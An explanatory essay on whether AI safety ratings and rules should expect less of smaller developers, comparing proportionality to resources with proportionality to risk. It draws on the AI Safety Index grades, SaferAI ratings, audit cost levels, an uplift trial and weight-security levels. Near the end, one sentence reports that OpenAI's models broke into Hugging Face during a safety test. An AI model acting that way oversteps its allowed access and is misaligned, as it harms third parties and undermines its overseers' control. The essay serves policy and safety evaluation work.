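# Should Smaller AI Developers Be Graded by Their Resources or by the Risk of Their Models?

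## What does proportionality mean when a smaller AI developer is graded?

An AI safety rating is a published judgement of how well a developer of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, guards against the harm its models could do. The rater draws up a rubric (a list of criteria, with a scale for each), gathers evidence on every developer and converts it into a score or letter grade. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The research group SaferAI and the website AI Lab Watch also publish assessments.

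Outsiders want such judgements because they can see very little of what happens inside an AI company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers as the people with most at stake, all of whom need some way to check that a company's promised safeguards exist.

Much of what raters look for costs money, and the same expense is harder for a smaller developer to afford. A smaller developer here means a company that trains general-purpose models with far less revenue or staff than the largest ones. Some people conclude that raters and lawmakers should expect less of such a company, partly for fairness and partly because they fear that equal demands would protect incumbents, the large developers that are already established. Others answer that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company trains it. Both groups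 say they want proportionate standards, but the first means proportionate to the company's resources and the second means proportionate to the model's risk.

### The three practices in dispute

The first practice is keeping a dedicated safety team, which finds out what harm a model could do through misuse or its own misbehaviour and builds protections against it. The team tests for skills such as hacking, watches how the company uses its own models, and usually writes the safety framework, the developer's written policy on how it finds, measures and limits severe risks. The Future of Life Institute, one of the raters, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at Elon Musk's company xAI and told it to build one. Such a team is harder for a small company to maintain because the work depends more on the model than on the company's size. Finding out whether a model could help someone make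 a pathogen takes much the same expertise at a company of a hundred people as at one of ten thousand.

Third-party evaluation means that people independent of the developer test its model or review the developer's own tests. A developer has reasons to be lenient when testing its own product, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, adds that outside evaluators are far more numerous than any in-house team and have more varied backgrounds, so they notice different things.

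Third-party evaluations vary widely in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, roughly the best of current practice, for all "frontier" developers, defined as those whose models are at most a year behind the best. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the best. Nobody can yet carry out levels 3 and 4. Costs rise with the level, so any claim about whether a small company can afford third-party evaluation needs to specify the level.

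The last practice is security strong enough to stop theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which hold its abilities. Training a leading model takes vast computing power and data, but a thief who copies the weights can skip training and run the model with no restrictions or monitoring. Researchers at RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, estimated that running such a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). They catalogued 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and warned that a strong defence against one kind of attack does not protect against the others.

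They also defined five security levels by the attacker that each one would probably stop:

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

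The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* begins to turn the highest security level into detailed requirements. The right level depends on who would want the model, and a state that wants a particular set of weights has no reason to send weaker hackers because the owner is a start-up. If anything, the start-up is an easier target. The one large exception is a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download. As RAND points out, such a developer gains nothing by securing its own copies, so the question becomes whether it should have published the weights.

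### Proportionate to what?

Proportionality to resources means expecting less of a developer that has less money or staff. Proportionality to risk means expecting more of a developer whose models could do more harm, whatever its size. People easily confuse the two. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* does so when it calls regulation proportionate if obligations match the associated risk, so that organisations have the resources to comply. But matching obligations to risk does not ensure that organisations can comply, because a small company with a very risky model may be unable to afford obligations that match its risk.

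Lawyers have a more exact test, and the people who drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI spelled it out. The Code is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the heading "Proportionality to Risks", Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, wrote that a measure must be:

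- suitable to achieve the desired end;
- necessary to achieve it;
- no more of a burden than the end justifies.

Proportionality can be applied to outside testing of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Such testing is suitable if it can detect the danger, and necessary if nothing lighter, such as the developer's own tests, would work as well. The burden is acceptable if it is not excessive relative to the aim of preventing an attack. None of these steps involves comparing the burden with the developer's finances.

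A company's size can still affect whether a measure is proportionate. Suppose, using invented figures, that testing costs $1 million. That is 0.02 per cent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $5 billion, and 5 per cent for one that brings in $20 million. The burden is heavier for the smaller company, and someone applying the third part of the test may take that into account, but only by weighing it against the harm that the testing could prevent. If the harm is mass death, 5 per cent of revenue looks cheap. If it is an occasional rude answer, even 0.02 per cent may be too much. Size can also affect which measures are necessary: a company where only four people can reach the weights may need fewer controls against insiders than one where four hundred can. In both cases size matters because it affects burden or risk, so being small is not enough to show that a measure fails the test.

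The examples in the draft follow the same logic. Oliver and colleagues wanted stricter measures for graver risks, and also for uncertain risks of severe harm. They suggested "if-then" rules, which require a certain safeguard when a model is found to have a certain capability. A separate principle addressed the provider's size and called for simpler ways for small companies to comply. The final *Code of Practice* (2025) also treats risk and size separately, in one recital that ties scrutiny to risk and another that allows some relief for smaller firms.

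One exemption in the final *Code of Practice* shows how proportionality to risk can reduce a developer's obligations. A developer that signs the code need not meet its security commitment for a model that is less capable than some other model whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it. The exemption depends entirely on the model and applies regardless of the developer's size.

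### Five ways of being small

"Small" is ambiguous because people measure a developer's size in at least five ways: revenue, number of staff, valuation (what investors think the company is worth), the computation used to train its models, and how far those models trail the best ones. A developer that is small by one measure is often not small by another.

In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek was behind by capability but large by valuation, and any count of its staff would have been out of date within months. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had used it in 2025 as an example of a small entity that could build an influential and potentially risky model. When the Future of Life Institute chose companies for its 2026 ratings that spring, DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable, though it released a new one, V4, soon after. In June, Li (2026) reported in *Inside DeepSeek's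 US$7.4 billion funding raise* that the company's first outside investors had valued it at more than $50 billion, which made it China's most valuable AI start-up. About a week later it announced that it would at least double its staff in every department, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026). It was still expanding fast in October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026).

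Headcount can also make OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI look small beside ordinary big businesses, according to the California report, while a huge company in another industry that only dabbles in AI looks enormous. Headcounts are also hard to compare. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI companies, counts only the AI division at a conglomerate such as Google, but its figure for OpenAI includes support staff whose counterparts at Google work outside the AI division. Companies also differ in how much work they outsource. Revenue can mislead too, because many reported annual figures are a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which for a fast-growing company can be far more than it earned in the past twelve months.

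Legal definitions of company size often combine measures. In EU law, an SME (small or medium-sized enterprise) has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A small mid-cap (SMC) is too large to be an SME but has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A company with 150 staff, a €200 million turnover and a €200 million balance sheet is therefore neither, though most people would call 150 staff small.

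Training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), measures what went into one model and is a weak measure of the company as a whole. Distance behind the best models is the only one of the five measures that describes what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues chose it to define the frontier because capabilities bear more directly on risk than spending does, though they concede that spending and computation are easier for officials to administer.

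A rule that applies only to some developers needs a measure and a threshold. A size trigger imposes a duty above a set revenue, headcount or spending figure, and a compute trigger does so above a set amount of training computation. A capability trigger applies once a model can do specified things or performs near the best models. The AI Act combines the last two. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models cover a "model with systemic risk", one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

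### Developers A, B and C

Three hypothetical developers illustrate the disagreement. Developer A is large and has one of the best models in the world. Developer B has 150 staff and an equally capable model. Developer C also has 150 staff, but its model is far behind. All three release their models in the same way, and C's model lags in dangerous skills as well as in general ability. The lag in dangerous skills has to be assumed separately because Brundage and colleagues warn that a model trained on certain kinds of data can be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general tests.

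| Developer | Staff | Model | Proportionality to resources | Proportionality to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large | Among the best | Expect much | Expect much |
| B | 150 | As capable as A's | Expect less | Expect much |
| C | 150 | Far behind | Expect less | Expect less |

The two principles give the same answer for A and C, though for different reasons, and differ only on B. Much of the dispute about smaller developers may therefore be irrelevant. If nearly all of them resemble C, a rater could follow either principle and give similar grades. But if many resemble B, or if even one does and has a sufficiently dangerous model, the choice of principle matters a lot.

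C's case also shows why a size-blind standard, one that requires the same of every developer regardless of size, may not be proportionate to risk. A rater who demanded SL4 security from all three companies would be size-blind but would make C pay for security that its model does not warrant. A standard proportionate to risk would hold A and B to the same requirements regardless of size, and would require less of C because its model poses less risk.

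### A grade and a legal duty

The consequences of falling short also matter. A poor grade affects a developer only through how readers respond. A customer might pick a rival, a journalist might write a story, or an engineer might turn down a job offer. That can be a lot of pressure, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* predicts that companies will compete on safety once outsiders can see and verify what each one does. A company that cannot meet a legal duty, however, may have to pay a penalty or keep its product off the market.

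A lack of resources is therefore a stronger argument against a duty than against a grade. Brundage and colleagues accept that small start-ups unable to manage even a low-level audit might give up on launching a product, which is a loss if the product was harmless. A poor grade doesn't stop B from launching. Readers learn from it that nobody independent has tested B's model, which is useful to know whether B skipped the testing to save money or out of carelessness. If the rater marks B up for being small without saying so, readers who see the same grade for A and B will assume that the two models have had the same checks.

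Grades can become something like duties, though. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, and an official or an insurer could use a published rating in the same way. A bad grade could then do as much harm as a fine to a company of 150 people that depends on two or three big contracts.

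## How do current safety ratings treat smaller developers?

The best-known safety rating, the *AI Safety Index*, makes no allowance for company size. In summer 2026 its reviewers judged nine companies on grading scales that, according to the Future of Life Institute, set consistent expectations "regardless of company size or geography". Three of them, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, are smaller developers by revenue, and none of the three scored above 0.9 out of 4.3. Limited resources don't fully explain these low scores, because much of what the three failed to do would have cost them very little, and some far richer companies did no better.

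### From evidence to a grade

The Institute chooses which companies to grade mostly by how capable their models are. For the summer edition, its staff consulted the April 11 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of models, and considered whether each company was still investing in frontier models. A developer like the hypothetical C, whose model is far behind, would normally not be graded. The Institute makes exceptions because it wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, which joined the list in this edition, is the only European company.

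Staff then collected evidence up to June 3 from company documents, research papers, news reports and benchmarks (standard tests of models). They also emailed every company a 35-question survey. They sorted this information under 37 indicators, each covering one practice or outcome, such as whether a company pays outsiders for finding flaws in its models. The indicators fall into six domains: Risk Assessment (6), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). Existential Safety covers a company's preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

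The seven reviewers then read the evidence sheets and gave every company one letter grade in each domain, grading only the domains they knew well. In Risk Assessment, for example, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review, and an F means no credible assessment. Reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

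Because the domains count equally, an indicator tends to weigh more in a domain that has fewer of them. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. If every reviewer weighted those four equally, whistleblowing would make up an eighth of the overall score, while all six Risk Assessment indicators together make up a sixth. This helps a company with little money, since a whistleblowing policy costs far less than a programme of dangerous-capability tests.

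The Institute adjusts for geography only in the background it gives reviewers. Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments than American ones and may instead follow draft laws and government standards, so the evidence sheets summarise the relevant Chinese rules. The published method describes no similar briefing about company size. If anything, the legal background works against small companies, because it includes state laws that bind only large developers, such as an Illinois requirement for a yearly outside audit. Reviewers choose their own weights, so they could still grade a small company more leniently, but readers couldn't tell because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

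### The nine grades

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
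| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Institute's report mostly advises the low scorers to put their policies and governance in writing. It urges Mistral to publish a full safety framework and an account of its governance, engage seriously with existential safety, and improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. It tells both DeepSeek and Z.ai to publish a framework and governance structure, set up and publicise a whistleblowing policy, and do their own safety research instead of deferring to regulators. Alibaba Cloud, which belongs to one of China's largest companies, got the same list word for word. Only the research and the better benchmark results call for much technical work.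 The report doesn't tell any of the four companies to run an expensive trial or hire outside testers.

When the news agency AFP asked Mistral about its last place, the company answered that the index's framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. It did not cite a lack of resources. Mistral, like DeepSeek and Z.ai, releases models that anyone can download and modify, so its objection concerns openness. That objection has some force for the indicator on whether a company stops users from training the safeguards out of its models, but none for whistleblowing, because a company can publish a whistleblowing policy however it releases its models.

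### What the indicators cost

The Institute does not list costs for its indicators, so sorting them by cost takes some judgement. Three of them need explaining first. A human uplift trial is a controlled experiment that tests whether a model helps people do dangerous tasks better. A bug bounty is a reward for outsiders who find and report flaws. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company gives its model before a user types anything.

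| What it takes | Number | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial money or specialist staff | 9 | All of Risk Assessment (including uplift trials, outside testing and bug bounties); monitoring models used inside the company; safety research; support for outside researchers |
| Next to nothing | 12 | All of Information Sharing (including publishing the system prompt, signing voluntary commitments and answering the survey); publishing a whistleblowing policy; the quality of that policy |
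| Something in between, or mainly good conduct | 16 | All of Current Harms; all of Safety Frameworks; a written strategy for existential safety; company structure; the record on whistleblowers |

The indicators that are most expensive to meet disadvantage smaller developers less than one might expect, because the large companies fail them too. The Institute found no uplift trial for any of the nine flagship models it examined, although Anthropic had run such trials for an earlier model. It also found no company that had commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations.

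The companies do differ on outside testing before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all arranged some. Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned none, and the Institute found no details of any at the other four. The same four companies that arranged testing run bug bounties, as does xAI, though xAI's excludes the behaviour of its models. Anthropic offers the largest reward for a single find, at $35,000. The prize money alone would hardly stop a smaller company from running a modest scheme, though it would also need someone to read the reports.

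Money helps a developer's grade most directly in Existential Safety. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Institute says these three outscored the rest only because they had done more relevant research and given more support to outside researchers. A company with 150 staff would struggle to match that, but Meta, Alibaba Cloud and xAI could afford to, and they also got an F.

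A lack of money is least convincing as an excuse on indicators that cost little to meet. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, while Google DeepMind and Meta have disclosed parts of theirs or related rules. Only Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts, so xAI, which received a failing grade, does better on this indicator than Google or OpenAI. Z.ai answered all or part of the Institute's survey, while DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and xAI did not. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, told AFP that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

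Converting the domain letter grades back into numbers shows roughly how much the expensive practices matter. Anthropic leads Mistral by a total of 14.6 points across the six domains. Risk Assessment and Existential Safety, which contain all nine expensive indicators, account for 3.6 of those points, about a quarter. Governance and Information Sharing account for 5.6, nearly two-fifths. Safety Frameworks and Current Harms contribute equally to the rest. These figures are approximate because each letter covers a range of scores, and Existential Safety also includes a strategy document that any company could write. Still, Mistral would have remained far behind if reviewers had ignored both domains with expensive indicators.

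Mistral could also raise its grade substantially without a large testing budget. If it matched Meta's C- for its safety framework, Google DeepMind's C- for governance and OpenAI's B- for information sharing, its overall score would be about 1.0 even with zeros in the other three domains. That would earn it a D and fifth place, ahead of Alibaba Cloud.

This estimate somewhat understates the cost of the cheap route. Writing a framework takes a few people a few months at most, but keeping its promises may require tests and security that a small company finds hard to afford. Published promises can also expose a company to legal claims. A careful small developer might therefore say little to avoid promising what it cannot deliver, and it would score lower on the index as a result. This explains less well why a developer would not publish a system prompt or a whistleblowing policy, since neither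 commits it to buying anything.

### Does size explain the scores?

Revenue and headcount are awkward measures of what these nine companies can afford, because even a small AI division at Google, Meta or Alibaba can draw on the whole group's funds. Sorting the developers by who backs them financially is cruder, but it better indicates whether a company could have paid for more safety work.

| Backing | Developers and scores | Average |
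|---|---|---|
| A parent group with revenue above $100 billion a year | Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Other developers with very large funds | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, xAI 0.65 | 1.86 |
| Smaller developers, by revenue | Z.ai 0.88, DeepSeek 0.47, Mistral 0.33 | 0.56 |

Smaller developers score lower on average, and the two lowest scores are theirs. DeepSeek's high valuation makes it a doubtful member of the group, but moving it up a row would not change the general pattern. Scores within the richer groups vary widely. Anthropic's is four times xAI's, and the two highest scores belong to companies without a giant parent. A lack of money cannot explain the low scores of Alibaba Cloud and xAI.

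Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are useful to compare because both work under Chinese national rules and neither has published a safety framework. Alibaba Cloud has a very large parent company and Z.ai does not, yet their scores differ by 0.01. DeepSeek is also Chinese and scored well below both.

A company's safety score can also change while its wealth stays much the same. In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute placed Meta, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and DeepSeek in one tier, well behind the leaders, and found major gaps in all five companies' risk disclosures, safety frameworks and governance. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported that by summer Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Meta had published a more detailed framework and carried out more evaluations. xAI had skipped the survey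 for the first time, and reviewers condemned it because its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, including minors. These changes had little to do with money, and xAI had even gained a richer owner. *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) lists it as SpaceXAI, after Elon Musk's rocket company.

Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of size from other factors that might affect the grades. All three smaller developers release their best models for download, and two of them are Chinese. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both the strongest models and the best grades, so closeness to the frontier fits the ranking better than the wealth of a company's owner does. Companies at the frontier may test more because their models worry them more, or because journalists and governments watch them more closely, but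 the index doesn't provide enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

A more serious problem is that most of the evidence comes from what companies choose to publish. The Institute concedes that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A small company with careful engineers but nobody to write reports would look much like a careless one. Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the lack of governance information from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

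The Institute does not try to grade what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Of the three practices at the centre of the dispute over smaller developers, the index covers outside evaluation fairly well, safety teams indirectly, and protection of the weights hardly at all.

Benchmarks provide a partial check, because outsiders can run them on a model whatever its developer publishes. The index includes AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 requests that a model should refuse. Z.ai's model refused 94 per cent of them, the best result of the eight companies with a score and well above Google's 77 per cent. Mistral's model had the worst result, refusing 40 per cent. On a second set of safety tests, Stanford's HELM Safety, Alibaba's model came first with 0.98 out of 1 and Mistral's came last with 0.67. A small developer can evidently train a model to refuse harmful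 requests, and Mistral's poor grade reflects more than missing documentation. However, anyone can download Z.ai's model, and the Institute found no protection against users who retrain it to stop refusing.

### How other raters handle size

SaferAI now grades only safety frameworks, partly to avoid favouring large companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that SaferAI's first ratings drew on every public document a company had produced. Developers differ greatly in how much they publish, so this could tilt the results towards larger ones. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

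Its standard is very demanding and still does not vary with a company's size. Stelling and colleagues derived 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent and gave equal weight to four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Companies can get full marks on some criteria in more than one way. For instance, a company that does not evaluate its models rigorously in-house can earn the same score by committing to rigorous evaluation by outsiders. This helps a developer without a large safety team, if it can pay the outsiders.

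Scores were again only loosely related to company size. The twelve companies ranged from 8 per cent (the Canadian start-up Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18. Another start-up, Magic, scored 11. But G42, an Emirati company far smaller than Google or Microsoft, came third with 24 per cent, ahead of Meta (21), Google DeepMind (20), Microsoft (18) and Amazon (18). G42's score deserves some suspicion because SaferAI helped to write the company's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 51 per cent, so even the richest developers could easily improve their scores.

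SaferAI grades only published frameworks, which gives companies an incentive not to publish one. Cohere published a framework and came last, while Mistral and Z.ai, which had promised frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not published them, do not appear in the ranking. The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by giving low grades to companies without a framework. The two ratings are not fully independent, because the Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain, although its own reviewers do the scoring.

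The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has a shorter rubric for frameworks, which Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2024. It has seven criteria, graded from A to F. Stelling and colleagues criticise broad criteria such as "robustness" for leaving unclear which practices would satisfy them. That vagueness could help a small company, because a grader might accept a simple safeguard where a detailed checklist would require an elaborate one. It could also lead two graders to treat the same company differently. Alaga and colleagues did not grade any companies when they proposed the rubric, so they have no results showing whether either would happen.

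The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, assesses how open developers are about their main models, starting with a transparency report on each one. For the December 2025 edition, seven companies wrote their own reports and the Stanford team prepared the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A developer with no staff to spare could therefore still take part. However, the companies whose reports Stanford prepared included Alibaba, Anthropic and xAI, while two much smaller companies, AI21 Labs and Writer, wrote their own.

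## Which safety practices can a small developer not afford?

A developer with $50 million in annual revenue could pay for a basic outside audit and a modest set of tests for dangerous capabilities. A full safety team would take a much bigger share of its revenue. It can't protect itself against the most capable states, and even much larger companies can't do that alone.

Whether a small developer can afford a safety practice depends as much on what makes the cost grow as on its size. A fixed cost stays the same however many models a company releases, so it is hardest to afford for a company with little income. A variable cost grows with the number of models or with how much people use them, and a small company usually pays less. Some costs also rise with capability, because a stronger model needs harder tests and attracts better-equipped thieves.

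### A safety team

Developers rarely publish what their safety teams cost, so any total depends on assumptions. If each specialist costs $500,000 a year in pay, benefits and computing, a team of 12 costs $6 million a year.

The biology experiment described below took four people's full attention for more than a year, one of its organisers wrote in an account for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The experiment studied only one danger. The same organiser thought that recent filters against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse had probably taken teams of software engineers months to build.

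Most of a safety team's cost is fixed. The team can reuse its tests and safeguards on a second model, but a company that releases only one model must still employ the team. The cost also grows with the model's capability, since a more capable model can do harm in more ways.

The cost of monitoring, by contrast, scales with how much computing a developer uses. OpenAI uses 20 per cent of its computing to monitor its own systems, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A smaller company that monitored its systems as closely would pay a similar percentage of a much smaller computing bill.

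Hiring may be a bigger obstacle than funding. The organiser writing for METR said the main barrier to more such experiments was finding talent, especially people who are excellent at running operations, and ranked it ahead of money. A small developer has to compete with established developers for these people, and if it has only two or three of them, one resignation can stop the work.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

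Running an existing test is cheap. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, spent $2,767 running seven popular benchmarks on OpenAI's o1. That figure is only a rough guide, because the benchmarks measured general skills and o1 is now an old model. The cost recurs with every model and rises the more the model reasons. In those tests, o1 produced more than 44 million tokens, compared with about 5.5 million for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason step by step.

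Building a new test costs far more. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model can help with laboratory problems, cost about $0.4 million, and that LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. The cost is fixed, because the same test can be used on any number of models, but it recurs because models now beat most such tests within months.

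Hacking tests can be expensive because they can require buying information about unpublished software flaws, known as zero-days. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a client who wanted a harder version of a popular test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws of this kind. Canal's team would have to buy zero-days at $50,000 to $100,000 each, or up to $1 million for ten, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

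A developer with a weak model can avoid much of this expense. Companies could once use biology benchmarks to help rule out danger, because their models scored below human experts. The hypothetical developer C, whose model is far behind, may still be able to do so for a few thousand dollars. Developer B's model would match or beat the experts, and a high score doesn't show whether the model would help a real person do harm, so B needs more expensive evidence.

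*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a human uplift trial that took four people more than a year. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. The models seemed to help with individual steps but had no significant effect on whether people completed the three core tasks.

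The trial cost $1.9 million, which is 3.8 per cent of $50 million in revenue. Most of that cost was fixed, because it is simple to give participants another model once they are in place. The participants used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so if the three had split the cost equally, each would have paid about $630,000. The result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk. A developer that relied on benchmarks alone might have paid for safeguards it didn't yet need.

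A study done entirely on computers doesn't need a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested two groups of novices, of 10 and 47 people, on written questions and coding tasks. Such a study should be easier for a small company to copy, but it can't show whether someone who answers correctly on a screen could also carry out the procedure by hand.

Time is a harder problem than money here. Developers typically release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, and four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. The trial's organiser therefore suggested running shared trials about twice a year, with quicker benchmark tests of each model in between. This schedule works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release. Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their weights and cannot recall them, so the cheapest schedule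 suits these smaller developers worst.

### Outside audits

Brundage and colleagues give rough prices for their four levels of assurance and stress that the estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditors can see | Duration | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several versions of one system, and a little internal information | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Deeper access to key systems, internal documents, staff across the company | Months at least | $1 million or more |
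| 3 and 4 | Every system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Years, or without end | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 audit covers a single system, so the cost grows with the number of models. Its findings can also go out of date within weeks if the model or its filters change. A level 2 audit deals more with how the company works, and auditors don't have to start that part from scratch for each model. Level 2 is the target for developers closest to the frontier, so audit costs also rise with capability.

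The extra money for a level 2 audit buys protection against a different kind of failure. Level 1 auditors can miss differences between the company's documents and what its staff do. Level 2 auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, so they can catch it choosing only the flattering results.

Small developers have one advantage in auditing. A level 1 audit, the cheapest kind, normally provides little assurance about a company as a whole, because the company may have riskier models that the auditors never see. Brundage and colleagues make an exception for a company that does almost nothing besides develop the audited system. A start-up with one model can therefore get more assurance from a level 1 audit than Google could.

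The audit fee doesn't include the time the company's own staff spend on the audit. Level 2 auditors interview people in safety, security, policy and product, and at a company of 150 those may be the same few people trying to finish the model. Delaying the release can cost more than the auditors do. If a small developer expects $20 million a year from a new model, waiting three weeks to release it postpones about $1.2 million in sales, twice the top estimate for a level 1 audit. A large company can keep selling its older models while it waits.

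Yet some of the developers that could most easily pay for a delay won't accept one. Evaluators told Axios that they sometimes get days with a new model where they used to get weeks, and that they often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lack of money doesn't explain these restrictions, so a small developer could do better than a rich one here by giving its testers proper access.

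Investigating an accident is a separate expense that nobody can plan for. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a safety test. METR's inquiry used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's model, TNW reported, largely to read the records of about 1,200 AI agents and more than 70,000 messages. A company that runs fewer agents would have less to read. OpenAI gave METR the credits, which presumably cost OpenAI less than their list price. A small developer without a strong model of its own might have to pay another company full price.

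### Security against criminals, insiders and states

Prices for the lower and middle security levels are hard to find, partly because they depend on what a company already has. But even a tiny AI company can afford first steps such as multifactor authentication, a second check when someone logs in. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) report in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that auditors who checked a sample of US defence contractors in 2019 found some without it.

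SL3, the level meant to stop organised criminals and disloyal insiders, requires more of staff, because a company has to limit who can access the weights and monitor those who can. The highest levels can slow work severely. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, who co-leads a group working on SL5, warned that dividing staff into sealed compartments, as secret government programmes do, would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount. Thiergart also doubted that engineers would agree to move to remote data centres.

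A small company can't match the spending of state attackers. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, at least eight times the revenue of a $50 million company. A state can also use the same tools against many targets, so attacking one more start-up costs it little.

The highest security level, SL5, is beyond any ordinary company's budget. Nevo, who led RAND's original work on the levels, estimated in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars, and proposed that the US government should own them. At $20 billion, the facilities would cost 400 times a small developer's annual revenue and twice that of a company earning $10 billion a year.

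Security is mostly a fixed cost, since the same guards and access controls can protect one model or ten. That cost rises steeply with capability because a more dangerous or valuable model attracts stronger attackers.

RAND defined the levels in 2024, and that September Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3. By May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though some were much further behind. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* followed in May 2026, and that July a workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards institute, included talks on the SL5 work and on a RAND standard for SL3. The SL3 standard may matter more to small developers, who could follow a published list of measures instead of designing their own.

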